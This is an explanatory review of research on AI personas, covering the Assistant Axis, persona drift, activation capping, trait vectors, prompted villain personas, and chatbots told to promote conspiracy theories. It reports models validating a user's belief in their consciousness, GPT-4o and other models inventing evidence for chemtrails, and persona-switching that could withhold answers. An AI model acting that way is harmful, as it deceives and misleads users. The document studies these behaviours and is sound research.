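The researchers began with a list of 275 roles, such as gamer, oracle and hive. For each role, another model wrote five system messages that assigned it. The researchers combined these with 240 questions that different characters should answer differently, such as what they think of people who take credit for others' work, which gave 1,200 replies per role. They also collected 1,200 replies to the same questions from the model in its default state.

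A judge model then sorted the replies by whether the model had played the role fully, partly or not at all. Lu and colleagues discarded the failures and averaged the activations at a middle layer over every token of the remaining replies to get a *role vector*. A role that a model played fully in some replies and partly in others could have two vectors, so each model ended up with between 377 and 463 vectors.

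To find out how the roles differ, the researchers used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. Depending on the model, 4 to 19 directions accounted for 70% of the variation among role vectors. The first direction was much the same in all three models, with correlations above 0.92 between any two. It had fantastical characters such as bards, ghosts and leviathans at one end and evaluators, reviewers and consultants at the other.

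On the first component, the default Assistant lay almost at the consultants' end, 0.03 from the extreme on a scale from 0 to 1 that spans all the roles. On the next nine components it was near the middle, at least 0.27 from either extreme. The component on which the roles differ most therefore also roughly separates the Assistant from all the others.

Lu and colleagues then defined the *Assistant Axis* directly, as a difference between two averages:

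v = average activation of the default Assistant − average of the fully played role vectors.

A reply's position on the axis is the projection of its activations onto *v*. It is high when the activations resemble the Assistant's and low when they resemble those of the other roles. In every model, *v* closely matched the first principal component.

The axis describes only part of a model's internal activity. In a sample of 18,777 ordinary chat replies, all the persona components together accounted for 19.4% to 33.6% of the variation in activations, depending on the model. Much of the rest probably reflects the subject and wording of the reply. Lu and colleagues also doubt that a straight line can capture the Assistant completely, and their list of roles leaves out many possible characters.

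### The axis before post-training, and what happens when it moves

Lu and colleagues fed replies from the Gemma 2 27B chat model to the base model it came from and repeated the analysis. The principal components were nearly identical, which shows that the base model already distinguished the same kinds of character when processing replies it had not written.

The researchers also used *steering*, which adds a multiple of a chosen direction to a model's activations while it runs. They took the axis from the chat versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B, added it to the activations of the base versions, and had these complete phrases such as "My job is to". Steering towards the Assistant made the base models speak more often as therapists and consultants and less often as people with a religious purpose. The Assistant therefore seems to have grown out of helpful human characters already present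 in the base model, and to have acquired its identity as an AI later.

Steering a chat model away from the Assistant made it more likely to take on another identity. Lu and colleagues tested this with 50 roles close to the Assistant, such as lawyer and debugger, which models normally take on while still identifying as an AI. Without steering, Qwen gave its real name and developer when it was told it was a debugger and asked its name. With moderate steering, it said it was Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. Strong steering often led to mystical, theatrical prose.

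The same system message can thus have a weak or strong effect, depending on how close the model's activations are to the Assistant. If a conversation has already moved a model away from the Assistant, a request to adopt a persona may work better than it would have at the start.

### Conversations that cause drift

*Persona drift* is a gradual move away from the Assistant persona during a conversation. To study it, Lu and colleagues had other models play the user in four kinds of conversation: coding help, writing help, therapy-like talk, and philosophical discussion about AI. They ran 100 conversations of each kind, each with up to 15 turns, and gave the tested model no system message. They used three different models as the user so that the results would not depend on the habits of one.

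Coding and writing kept all three models close to the Assistant. Therapy-like and philosophical conversations moved them well away from it, although no one had asked for a different persona. The models were furthest from the Assistant after users pressed them to reflect on their own nature, demanded to know what their experiences felt like, disclosed emotional distress, or asked for writing in a specific voice. Requests for checklists, technical explanations and edits kept the models close to the Assistant.

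A model's position on the axis seems to depend mainly on the user's latest message, more than the word "drift" suggests. A statistical summary of that message's meaning explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the reply had moved from the one before. A run of practical questions can bring the model back. In one conversation that began by casting Qwen as a broker of insider information, enough requests for ordinary explanations returned it to the Assistant's range.

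A reply can be far from the Assistant without being harmful. Lu and colleagues had models play a role in one turn and then asked a harmful question in the next. The further the first reply was from the Assistant, the more often the second was harmful, but the correlation was moderate, between 0.39 and 0.52. Angels and demons were at similar distances from the Assistant, yet the demon role led to more harmful answers. Moving away from the Assistant allows other characters to appear, and the rest of the frame influences which one does.

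In one scripted test conversation, a simulated user came to believe that Qwen was becoming conscious and mentioned that relatives were worried. Qwen hedged at first but later told the user, "You are a pioneer of the new kind of mind". By then its activations were far from those of the Assistant persona. This example can't show how often real users receive such replies.

### Activation capping and its costs

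Lu and colleagues then tried to keep models near the Assistant with a method they call *activation capping*. It sets a minimum position on the axis and corrects any activation that falls below it:

h ← h − v × min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0).

Here *h* is the activation, *v* is the axis scaled to length one, ⟨h, v⟩ is the activation's position on the axis, and *τ* is the minimum position. Suppose the minimum is 5. An activation at position 7 stays as it is, because 7 − 5 = 2 and the smaller of 2 and 0 is 0. For an activation at position 3, the difference is −2, so the formula adds 2*v* and raises the position to 5. The formula changes the activation only along the axis.

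The method worked best when applied to several neighbouring layers at once (8 of 64 in Qwen and 16 of 80 in Llama). On 1,100 prompts that assigned a persona to draw out harmful replies, capping reduced the share of harmful replies from 83% to 41% in Qwen and from 65% to 33% in Llama, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Large language models can drift from helpful personas to harmful ones*. That is a cut of about half, though Lu and colleagues describe it as nearly 60%. When they replayed the conversation about consciousness with capping, Qwen no longer encouraged the user's belief.

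Capping did little to lower scores on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence, and some scores rose slightly. However, Lu and colleagues used these same tests to choose the best layers and minimum, so the results may make the method look better than it is. None of the tests measured fiction or role play, where holding a model near the Assistant would probably do the most damage. The minimum was also close to the average position of an ordinary Assistant reply, so capping probably alters many harmless replies a little. Capping did not prevent roughly 40% to 50% of the harmful replies.

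*Where is the Mind?* (2026), a small follow-up, replayed one of the drifting conversations on Qwen 3 32B and applied capping only while the model wrote its own tokens. The model stayed near the Assistant during its replies, as expected. While it processed the user's messages, its position was much the same with or without capping. The paper suggests that during the user's messages, the axis describes the user rather than the model. If so, the model must re-establish the Assistant persona for each reply, perhaps from stored traces of its earlier turns, rather than hold it continuously. The evidence is preliminary because it comes from one conversation.

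### Directions for single traits

The axis measures how far a model is from the Assistant but not what kind of character it is becoming. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes a way to find directions for single traits. The method starts from a trait and a short description, such as "sycophancy", meaning insincere flattery. It automatically generates prompts that encourage the trait and prompts that discourage it, collects replies to both and subtracts the average activations of one set from those of the other:

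trait vector = average activation with the trait − average activation without it.

Anthropic tested vectors mainly for evil, sycophancy and the tendency to make up facts, in two small models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. Adding the evil vector led a model to write about unethical acts, and adding the sycophancy vector led it to flatter the user, so the vectors affect behaviour rather than just correlate with it.

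To test whether the vectors could predict the effect of a frame, Anthropic wrote system messages that ranged from strongly discouraging a trait to strongly encouraging it. Even before the model began its reply, a trait's vector was more active on prompts that led to replies with that trait. An operator with access to the activations could therefore detect that a prompt is about to produce a malicious or flattering persona and step in before the user sees the reply.

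Subtracting the vector while the model writes can reduce the trait. Anthropic reports this for traits acquired through further training, but the subtraction also lowered the model's scores on a general knowledge test. Steering towards the bad trait *during* training worked better, because the model's parameters then had to change less to fit the bad examples. That remedy doesn't help when a prompt causes the shift, because a prompt doesn't change the parameters. But Marks and colleagues point out that system messages, examples in the prompt and training data all act on the same vectors, so subtraction may work for prompts too.

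"Persona Vectors" reports that a persona vector can be split into narrower features, such as psychological manipulation, insults and conspiracy theories, among others, for the evil vector. If these features tend to occur together in a model, a frame that activates one may also activate some of the others. This would help explain why GPT-3, given a few answers in a QAnon believer's voice, also gave conspiracist answers about vaccines.

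### How deep a prompted persona goes

An objection to the persona selection model is that a model may adopt a persona only superficially. If the model really selects a character, it should take on the character's values as well as its name. *Personascope* (Berczi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested this with two scores. One measures how firmly a model identifies as the persona, for example when a user asks it to step out of character. The other measures how far its behaviour shifts towards harm on prompts that involve values.

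Researchers gave GPT-4.1 the persona of Voldemort, the Harry Potter villain, in four ways: with examples in the prompt, with a two-sentence system message, and with two kinds of fine-tuning. All four versions introduced themselves as Voldemort. When asked how a leader could silence critical journalists, the version prompted with examples dropped the persona and refused. The other three gave advice, and the one given the system message did so in Voldemort's voice.

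The name alone is therefore weak evidence about the rest of the persona. The Marie Curie persona, a harmless control, produced firm identification but almost no shift towards harm. So did Spiral, a mystical persona of GPT-4o, which refused all 40 harmful requests. No combination produced a large shift in values with little identification.

The results depended as much on the model as on the method. With Voldemort in the system message, Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.96 out of 1 for identification and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.35. Claude seldom refused to answer the questions about its identity, but it often answered them as the Assistant. Berczi and colleagues think the likely reason is Anthropic's training of Claude's character.

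Berczi and colleagues' most surprising result was that the short system message matched or exceeded ordinary fine-tuning on every measure of identity in GPT-4.1. A sceptical reader of the post cited another study in which prompting and fine-tuning could differ greatly when users tried to break the persona. Berczi and colleagues' result held when they reworded the system message and used a second judge model. Other findings were less robust, and one effect fell from 80% of answers to none after they replaced a leading question with an open one. Most combinations also had only eight samples per question.

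*Many Are My Names* (Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) studied the same problem inside the model, using sparse autoencoders on Gemma 3 4B. The model replied to emotional messages as the Assistant or in one of four roles (a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot and a dog), and wrote stories about characters with strong emotions. A feature that makes the model validate the user's feelings was active in at least 99.5% of replies, whether the speaker was the Assistant, the robot or the dog. In the stories, nearly all the features tied to the Assistant's traits and identity were active in at most 2.2% of samples.

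An assigned role therefore seems to add to the Assistant rather than replace it, while a character in a story has little of the Assistant in it. Danilov and colleagues also found features that separate immersed performance from detached description. One was active in 4.3% of the Assistant's ordinary replies, 45% of replies for the teacher, whose manner was closest to the Assistant's, and at least 97.5% of replies for each of the other three roles. When the researchers suppressed these features, the model wrote like the Assistant trying to play a part.

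The main findings also held in Llama 3.1 8B, but both models are small and the roles were mild, so the findings may not apply to an extremist persona in a large model. They do suggest an answer to the costume objection, which is that examples in a prompt may be evidence for an Assistant who is playing Voldemort. Such an Assistant would use the name and still refuse to help silence journalists. The persona selection model can accommodate this, but it did not predict which prompts would produce an Assistant playing Voldemort and which would produce Voldemort himself.

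### Is there more to the model than its characters?

It is also unclear whether characters explain everything a chat model does. Marks and colleagues leave this open and describe a range of views. At one extreme, the model has its own alien goals and uses the Assistant as a mask. At the other, it resembles an operating system that runs characters and has no goals of its own. In between, post-training might create a simple mechanism that switches between personas.

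A model that switches between characters could mislead users without any character lying. In one example, a model can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. If developers train the model to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics, it could learn to play Alice most of the time and switch to Bob for questions about those Games. Bob would be honest in saying he doesn't know the answer, but the system as a whole would have withheld it.

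Outside the chat format, a chat model often behaves like a base model. When Claude Opus 4.6 was given a request for a poem about cats without the usual role markers, it continued the text as part of a data file for programmers. This behavior is hard to reconcile with the idea of a hidden agent that pursues its own goals in every context.

A coin-flip experiment showed an exception. The researchers wrote a user message saying that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would get a pleasant probability problem if a coin came up heads and a harmful task if it came up tails. They stopped the message just before the result and let the model complete it. Claude wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. It favored the side tied to the pleasant task across 50 variants, including ones that swapped heads and tails, while the base model gave both sides about equal chances.

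Claude was completing the user's words here, so the Assistant's preferences had affected text that the Assistant was not writing. Marks and colleagues suggest that the underlying model may have acquired preferences of its own, or that the Assistant's traits carry over into every character it plays. In either case, a chat model that continues a conspiracist thread may not predict the next post neutrally, and could write a milder one than a base model would.

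Some critics accept that context shapes a chat model's behaviour but reject the idea that the model selects from a fixed set of characters. People also infer who they are from their past behaviour and from what others tell them, and we don't describe this as choosing among ready-made personalities. On this view, a chat model has a *self-model*, a working idea of what it is that it can revise. An AI might identify with its parameters, a single conversation or a whole family of models, and human characters are not good templates for any of these.

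The persona selection model partly meets this objection, because it allows training to create new kinds of character. Marks and colleagues describe Claude's constitution as an attempt to create a character with traits that are rare in fiction, such as being comfortable with having no lasting memory. But the more of the Assistant's character is new, the less anyone can predict about it from the characters in the pretraining text. The two views agree on a good deal about framing, since both imply that a model uses clues in the prompt about who is speaking. They differ more over models that reflect on themselves at length, and over how far the growing scale of post-training will move the Assistant away from any human character. Marks and colleagues had not noticed their theory becoming less accurate during 2025, when post-training grew substantially, but they think it could.

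### Evidence from frontier models

No one appears to have published a replication of the Assistant Axis study on a frontier model (one of the most capable models of its time). The study required access to activations, which outsiders do not have for the leading commercial systems. Lu and colleagues also left out models trained to reason at length before answering and models that use only some of their parameters for each token. The axis may exist in such models too, but the effects could be much larger or smaller.

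Studies of frontier models' outputs have found mixed results. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026) compared human and model replies to 1,280 personal problems from Reddit. The human replies were those each community preferred, and the model replies came from GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, leading models in late 2025. The human replies offered comfort, challenge or practical help, depending on the forum. A judge model classed 46.2% of the human replies as mainly reassuring, compared with 91.3% to 99.8% of the models' replies. The models weren't given the forums' names, so the result shows only that implied frames barely changed the default persona.

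Personas can drift more in long sessions. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 frontier models from 10 organisations in long coding sessions and found substantial persona drift in some of them, mostly in how they described themselves and in their register. Neither a model's family nor its level of reasoning predicted how much it drifted, so a result from one frontier model may not apply to another. Coding was one of the activities that kept the models Lu and colleagues tested close to the Assistant, but those conversations lasted 15 turns at most.

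## Personas and positions set in the system message

An operator can change how a chat model answers by adding a sentence or two to the system message. The addition may give the model a character, such as a boxer or a dictator, or tell it which side of an argument to take. Users normally see only the replies.

### Toxicity under assigned personas

In an early large test, Deshpande, Murahari and colleagues (*Toxicity in ChatGPT*, 2023) used the system message to give 90 personas to GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model behind ChatGPT in March 2023. Sixty-nine were well-known people, 12 were ordinary names and nine were bare descriptions such as "a good person". The system message told the model to copy the persona's style and choice of words. A user message then asked for a comment, usually a negative one, on a subject such as a country, a religion or a profession.

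An automatic classifier scored the toxicity of each reply from 0 to 1. The researchers sent each request to the model five times and kept only the highest of the five scores. They also measured how often the model answered requests for toxic text instead of refusing.

| Persona | Toxicity | Requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.11 | 13% |
| A good person | 0.06 | 17% |
| Businesspeople | 0.15 | 52% |
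| Journalists | 0.29 | 70% |
| Dictators | 0.40 | 86% |
| A bad person | 0.62 | 96% |

The model answered about half of the requests as a businessperson, but as "a good person" it answered hardly more than it did with no persona. An older OpenAI model's estimates of how likely each persona was to be "bad" correlated at 0.7 with the toxicity of the replies. This fits the idea that the model giving the replies was drawing on descriptions of these people in its training text.

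The user's wording also affected toxicity. Averaged over the personas, toxicity was 0.13 when the user asked for something good about the subject, 0.17 when the request was neutral and 0.28 when the user asked for something bad. When the model completed a phrase taken from the web, toxicity was only 0.16 with dictator personas, compared with 0.09 without a persona. The phrase may have weakened the persona by suggesting a different writer, as the Wikipedia openings may have done in *BOLD*.

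Toxicity scores can't separate a persona's tone from the positions it takes. Giving GPT-3.5 Turbo the persona of the boxer Muhammad Ali roughly tripled toxicity, but at least part of the increase could come from imitating how he taunted opponents. The model is also several generations old, so its toxicity rates are weak evidence about current models.

### Conspiracist beliefs on a questionnaire

Later studies measured positions more directly. In *Do Androids Dream of Unseen Puppeteers?*, Corso, Pierri and De Francisci Morales (2025) gave models 126 statements from questionnaires that psychologists use to measure conspiracist thinking. The statements fell into five groups: nothing happens by coincidence, secret groups hold power, scientists can't be trusted, the truth is hidden from the public, and aliens have visited. The models were Gemma 3 27B, a version of it without safeguards, Qwen3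 32B and Mistral Small 24B. They rated each statement from 1 (strong disagreement) to 5 (strong agreement).

With no persona, the average score was 3.8 for hidden truths, 3.4 for coincidences and 2.2 for aliens. Corso and colleagues interpret the higher scores as moderate conspiracist leanings in the models. That interpretation is doubtful because the instruction in the system message was to "predict an answer", with no indication of whose, so a model could have been predicting what a typical respondent would say. General statements about hidden truths are also easier to accept than specific theories, since governments do keep secrets.

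The researchers then added descriptions based on real survey participants, balanced by age, sex, race, wealth and party. These personas moved the answers towards the neutral score of 3, so agreement rose where a model had disagreed with a conspiracist statement. Older, poorer, non-white and Republican personas scored higher than their opposites, which Corso and colleagues say matches surveys of people.

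Stating beliefs had a far larger effect than describing a person. In the third condition, the system message listed statements from one of the five groups as the respondent's beliefs, and the model then rated its agreement with statements from the same group or another. Average agreement rose above 4.5 in all five groups. For aliens, it rose by more than 2.3 points on a scale that spans four points. Answers to two control questionnaires barely changed, so the models had not started agreeing with everything.

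Agreement spread from one group of beliefs to another, as it had with GPT-3 and QAnon. But the imitation was imperfect, because the models' scores for open-minded thinking went up slightly, whereas people who score high on conspiracist thinking tend to score lower on it. Corso and colleagues did not test what the models would write outside the questionnaire.

### Political labels on 200,000 personas

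A label of a few words can also greatly change a model's scores on a political test. In *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models*, Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025) had seven open models answer the Political Compass Test as 200,000 invented personas. The test has 62 statements and places the respondent on two axes, economic (left to right) and social (libertarian to authoritarian), each running from −10 to 10.

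Most personas without a political label landed in the left-libertarian quadrant of the political map, where the models also fall by default. Personas spread more widely in larger models. They covered 35% of the map in the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 and 49% in the 70-billion version. In Qwen 2.5, coverage rose from 14% with 7 billion parameters to 37% with 72 billion. Occupation and interests had predictable effects, with business personas to the right of the average and history personas to the left.

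The researchers then put "right leaning authoritarian" or "left leaning libertarian" in front of every description. The table shows how far the average persona moved under the first label.

| Model | Economic axis | Social axis |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | +1.6 | +1.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | +5.6 | +6.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +4.5 | +3.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | +4.7 | +7.2 |

Llama 3.1 70B shifted on the social axis by more than four times the typical spread among personas (Cohen's *d* of 4.3, where 0.8 counts as large). Larger models seem to follow political instructions more fully, so greater capability doesn't by itself protect against a slanted system message.

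The left-libertarian label moved Llama 3.1 70B by only 1.0 and 1.9 points. The personas had started near that corner and had little room to move, so the small shift doesn't show that models resist left-wing instructions. Three of the four small models moved to the economic right under the label. Bernardelle and colleagues think small models can't express the economic nuance. Another possible reason is that "libertarian" in American English often means a supporter of free markets.

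### Eight political personas on Reddit

Both of those studies measured positions by choices on a fixed scale, although Corso and colleagues also collected a written justification for each answer. In *AI Propaganda factories with language models*, Olejnik (2025) had models write replies in 180 threads from the Reddit debating forum r/changemyview. The study used four models small enough to run on a good home computer and gave each of them eight personas, from far left to far right. Each persona specified an ideology, a communication style, a tone and an attitude towards the post. The models replied to both the original post and the comment that had changed the poster's mind, which made 11,520 replies in all.

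A judge model rated how well each reply matched its persona's style, tone and stance. The median rating was between 4.1 and 4.3 out of 5. Differences between the models that wrote the replies explained about 5% or less of the variation in ratings. The judge found no refusals.

Personas gave more extreme replies when they had to rebut someone. The judge classed a far-left or far-right reply as extreme if it was strongly worded and contained cues typical of the ideology. Depending on the model, 42% to 64% of direct replies were extreme, compared with 69% to 85% of rebuttals. A user who argues with such a persona may get more extreme text than one who only reads its first reply.

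Tone heavily affected these ratings. In rebuttals, the aggressive and sarcastic far-right persona was rated extreme in 94% to 97% of replies, and the empathetic and analytical one in 37% to 67%. The second may have expressed equally extreme views in calmer language. The judge, Qwen3 30B, was also one of the four models tested, and no human checked its ratings. The results support the claim that small models can maintain a political voice in short replies, but they are weaker evidence of how extreme the content was.

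Olejnik suggests that platforms could use the personas' consistency to detect automated accounts. But the experiment did not measure how consistent human posters are, which a platform would need to know to avoid flagging people who hold firm views.

### Does a questionnaire score predict what a model writes?

The questionnaire scores in the conspiracy and politics studies would help predict what a persona will write only if questionnaires predict behaviour. Song, Choi and colleagues (2025) tested this with eight open models in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*. They gave the models standard questionnaires on values and personality. They also used 104 real questions that people had put to chatbots, Reddit or an advice column, each with five possible replies. 681 people had rated which values and traits the replies expressed. The researchers computed the probability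 each model assigned to each reply to determine which values it favoured when answering a user.

Two questionnaires about values ranked a model's values similarly, with an average correlation of 0.74, but the correlation between a questionnaire and the model's reply probabilities was only about 0.3. People's questionnaire scores did help predict which of the replies they identified with.

Song and colleagues then put eight simple personas in the system message, such as a young person or a right-wing person. They compared the resulting shifts in values with differences between human groups in the European Social Survey. On their measure, 1 means the model's values shifted in the same direction as the human group's, 0 means no relation and −1 means the opposite direction. The average was 0.60 on the longer values questionnaire and −0.03 on the replies. For the right-wing persona, it was 0.70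 on the questionnaire and −0.69 on the replies. The personas changed which replies the models favoured, but not in the way you would expect from the questionnaire results.

One cause seems to be that it is obvious what a questionnaire measures. A statement about having "a forgiving nature" is plainly about agreeableness. The models could usually identify the trait or value behind such items, but could hardly do so for the realistic replies. When the researchers reworded the items to hide their purpose, the models' answers to items about the same trait became less consistent. A model told to be right-wing may thus recognise a question about tradition and give the expected answer, but still advise a user about a family quarrel much as it would without that instruction.

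The replies in this test were ready-made, so the result doesn't directly cover free writing. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, tested free writing, using questions designed for chatbots about habits such as refusing too often or adding unrequested disclaimers. Human raters judged 2,500 open-ended samples of the models' behaviour. The average correlation between the models' self-reports and the raters' judgements was 0.09. Only wordiness was moderately predictable, at 0.40. For people, *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) cites a correlation of about 0.47 between questionnaires about a specific behaviour and the behaviour itself. It also notes that earlier studies don't settle whether the gap in models comes from the questionnaire, the setting or the models themselves.

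*Your LLM, Your Style* (2026) reports that questionnaire answers and observed behaviour differed by 22.7 percentage points on average. Behaviour also varied with register. A model's profiles in two different registers had an average correlation of 0.76, but the correlation was as low as 0.37 in some cases. Even a good measurement of a persona in one kind of text may therefore not hold in another.

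The score of 4.5 under conspiracist conditioning shows that a model can answer as a believer would. Researchers have to let the model talk to people to find out whether a slanted system message also produces persuasive conspiracist text.

### Arguing for a conspiracy theory

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 American adults, in which a system message instructed a chatbot to argue for or against a conspiracy theory. People named a theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. Only those who gave a rating between 25 and 75 took part. Each participant then talked with the chatbot about the theory for a few minutes and rated their belief again. Participants knew that they were talking to an AI and that some information might be inaccurate, but not which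 side it had been instructed to argue.

The first experiment used a GPT-4o that the researchers had retrained to remove its safeguards. The system message asked for the most convincing case possible and allowed the model to invent evidence. Belief rose by 13.6 points when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 points when it argued against. The second experiment repeated this with the standard GPT-4o, which still had its safeguards. The standard model tried to promote the theory in 97% of conversations, as often as the retrained one. Belief rose by 11.9 points when it argued for the theory and fell by 12.9 points when it argued against. In both experiments, the difference in size between the rise and the fall was small enough to be due to chance. Fact-checking showed that about nine in ten of the theories were false.

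One participant in the second experiment thought there was a 49% chance that the government spreads chemtrails to control behaviour. GPT-4o endorsed the claim and made up evidence for it. The participant began to call for collective action and afterwards put the chance at 99%. This was an unusually large change. In the first experiment, only 7% of participants moved 40 points or more towards a theory, while 16% moved that far away from one.

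In these two experiments, participants did not find the promoting chatbot noticeably more biased than the debunking one. They rated its arguments as stronger, found it more collaborative, and said it gave them more new information. Costello and colleagues suggest that people enjoyed having a half-held belief confirmed. However, in their combined analysis of all four experiments, participants rated the debunking chatbot more favorably, so it is unclear which one people prefer.

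### Correcting the belief afterwards

Every participant who had heard the case for a theory then learned that the AI might have used false information. They had a new conversation with GPT-4o, which had the full transcript and rebutted the false claims one by one. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. In the second, it fell by 15.4 points, to 3.2 points below the start. The participant who had become almost certain about chemtrails ended at 10%.

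These corrections came under ideal conditions, none of which a user of a slanted commercial chatbot would have. They followed within minutes, participants had just read that the AI might have misled them, and the correcting model had access to exactly what the first one had claimed.

### An instruction to use only accurate claims

The third experiment changed only the system message. GPT-4o still had to argue for or against the theory, but now also had to "always use accurate and truthful arguments". The instruction cut the rise in belief by roughly two-thirds, to 4.6 points. Debunking worked about as well as before, lowering belief by 11.0 points.

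A fact-checking system built on another language model scored each claim out of 100, and claims below 40 counted as false. The share of false claims among those supporting the theories fell from 22.8% to 5.9%. GPT-4o could evidently already tell many of its false claims from true ones.

The instruction worked partly because it sometimes led GPT-4o not to follow the rest of the system message. In about 15% of the conversations, the model did not argue for the theory, and in many of these it presented accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory. Belief in the theory fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. Where the model did promote the theory, the effect was still 64% as large as without the instruction.

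A model can mislead with true statements by selecting suggestive facts and leaving out their context. Psychologists call this paltering, and a fact-checker who examines one claim at a time won't catch it. For example, contrails can last for hours and some aircraft spray chemicals, but stating these facts together without explanation could make the chemtrail theory sound plausible. An operator who wants honest persuasion would have to require the model to give an accurate overall impression as well as accurate claims.

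### Four newer models

The fourth experiment used Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 and GPT-5.2 with their normal safeguards, and allowed them to invent evidence. The table compares them with the three GPT-4o conditions. All figures come from conversations in which the system message told the model to promote the theory.

| Model | Change in belief (points) | Conversations with an attempt to promote it | False claims |
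|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | 97% | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o, standard | +11.9 | 97% | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o, accuracy instruction | +4.6 | 85% | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | 97% | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | 88% | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | 94% | 82.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | −14.0 | 21% | 3.6% |

GPT-5.2 lowered belief by 14 points when instructed to raise it. It argued against the theory in 62.5% of these conversations and openly refused in another 15.6%. The other three models complied almost every time. GPT-5.2 hadn't been instructed to be accurate, so the difference presumably comes from its training. Claude made false claims about half as often as Grok and Gemini but raised belief by at least as much, which again suggests that persuasion doesn't depend on a high rate of falsehoods.

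The comparison applies to particular versions of these models. Google replaced Gemini 3 Pro with Gemini 3.1 Pro while the experiment was running. GPT-5.2 shows that a developer can build a model that resists this kind of system message, but later models from the same company may behave differently.

### From belief to public posts

In the fourth experiment, participants also wrote a mock social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and rated how likely they were to share it. Five language models scored each post's stance with no information about which chatbot its writer had talked to.

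Debunking had a large effect. The proportion of participants who would probably share a post supporting the theory fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the proportion who would share one opposing it rose by 22.2 points. Promotion was much less effective. The proportion willing to share a supporting post rose by 8.8 points after participants talked to Claude, 8.5 after Grok and 4 after Gemini, but none of these increases was clearly distinguishable from chance. The same proportion fell by 20.8 points after participants talked to GPT-5.2.

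The three models that complied had changed people's private beliefs about equally in both directions, so belief alone can't explain the gap. Costello and colleagues think people are more careful about what they say in public, because sharing something false could harm their reputation. If so, slanted chatbots may change what people privately believe more than what they post. But nobody published anything in this experiment, and real posts might follow a different pattern.

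People who trusted AI more were easier to sway in both directions, while frequent users were harder to sway. Political views made no reliable difference. The experiments don't show how firm believers or firm sceptics would respond, since neither group could take part.

### Detecting a slanted system message from outside

A user who reads only one reply is unlikely to notice a hidden slant, because the reply can look reasonable when there is no other to compare it with. *Don't Change My View* (Kröger and Barkett, 2025) gives an example about abortion policy. With a plain system message, the model set out the main points of disagreement. When the system message described the model as a conservative Christian who never mentions their faith, it argued for protecting unborn children and supporting mothers.

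Their method compares many replies from different times. It needs no access to the model's parameters or system message, and it reuses a test that other researchers had designed to find out whether someone had copied a secret system message. An auditor asks a fixed set of questions several times each and saves the answers. Later, the auditor asks the same questions again. A separate program turns each answer into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The auditor averages the embeddings in each batch, to get μ₁ and μ₂, and measures how similar the averages are:

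s = cos(μ₁, μ₂).

The similarity will rarely be perfect, because a model's answers vary from run to run. To see how much difference chance alone would produce, the auditor pools the old and new answers to each question, shuffles them, splits them into two random batches and computes the similarity again. After many shuffles,

p = (number of shuffles with similarity no higher than s) ÷ (total number of shuffles).

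If the system message hasn't changed, the real batches should look like any random split. If *p* is below 0.05, the real batches differ more from each other than those in at least 95% of the random splits, and the auditor concludes that something has changed.

To test the method on subtle slants, Kröger and Barkett built 1,000 pairs of system messages by combining five neutral openings with 20 controversies and 10 ways of hinting at sympathy. One message described the model as a member of a community that had researched a theory, and told it to let its values influence its answers without mentioning them. The controversies included chemtrails and the flat Earth, but also some real events, such as Bridgegate, the politically motivated lane closures in New Jersey, so not every message expressed a conspiracist belief. A quarter of the pairs were meant as controls, with two identical messages.

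The questions asked about general political matters, such as economic inequality and what schools should teach, and never mentioned the theories. The published results cover 100 pairs each for GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. Over all 300 pairs, the test detected 185 of 186 changed messages and raised false alarms on 2 of 114 unchanged ones. It was also right on all 50 pairs in an experiment with Grok 4's long published system message and a version rewritten to favour conservative Christian views.

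These results show that the test detects changes, but not that it detects slant. Nothing had changed in the controls. A fairer control would have added a harmless sentence, such as one describing the model as a keen gardener, and the test might have flagged that too. Kröger and Barkett acknowledge that the method is so sensitive that even typing errors in a system message can trigger it. When the test flags a change, someone still has to compare the two batches for stance, preferably without knowing which is which.

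Regular monitoring produces more false alarms. An auditor who ran an independent test every week at the 5% level would have about a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, even if the operator changed nothing. A stricter threshold would reduce false alarms but make small changes easier to miss. The method also depends on the underlying model staying the same, so an ordinary update could look like a political intervention.

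The test will not detect a slant that was already present when the auditor collected the first answers. The auditor could try to avoid this by running the same model with their own neutral system message. However, most products have long system messages with legitimate instructions on tone and format, and the test would probably also flag the differences those instructions cause.

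## Requests to write a post, an essay or a story

A user can also openly ask for slanted text, without any help from the operator. Suppose someone asks a chat model to write a forum post by a person who believes that aircraft are spraying the population. The result may look just like the next post in a conspiracist thread, but a thread to continue suggests that a believer is writing, while a request suggests that the Assistant is writing something for a user.

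### The Assistant as ghostwriter

A model asked to write a post as a believer in chemtrails can do so, with or without a disclaimer. It can also soften the post so that the writer only wonders about the trails, or refuse and perhaps offer to explain contrails. Someone who wants to misuse the text can easily delete a disclaimer, but would have to rewrite a softened post.

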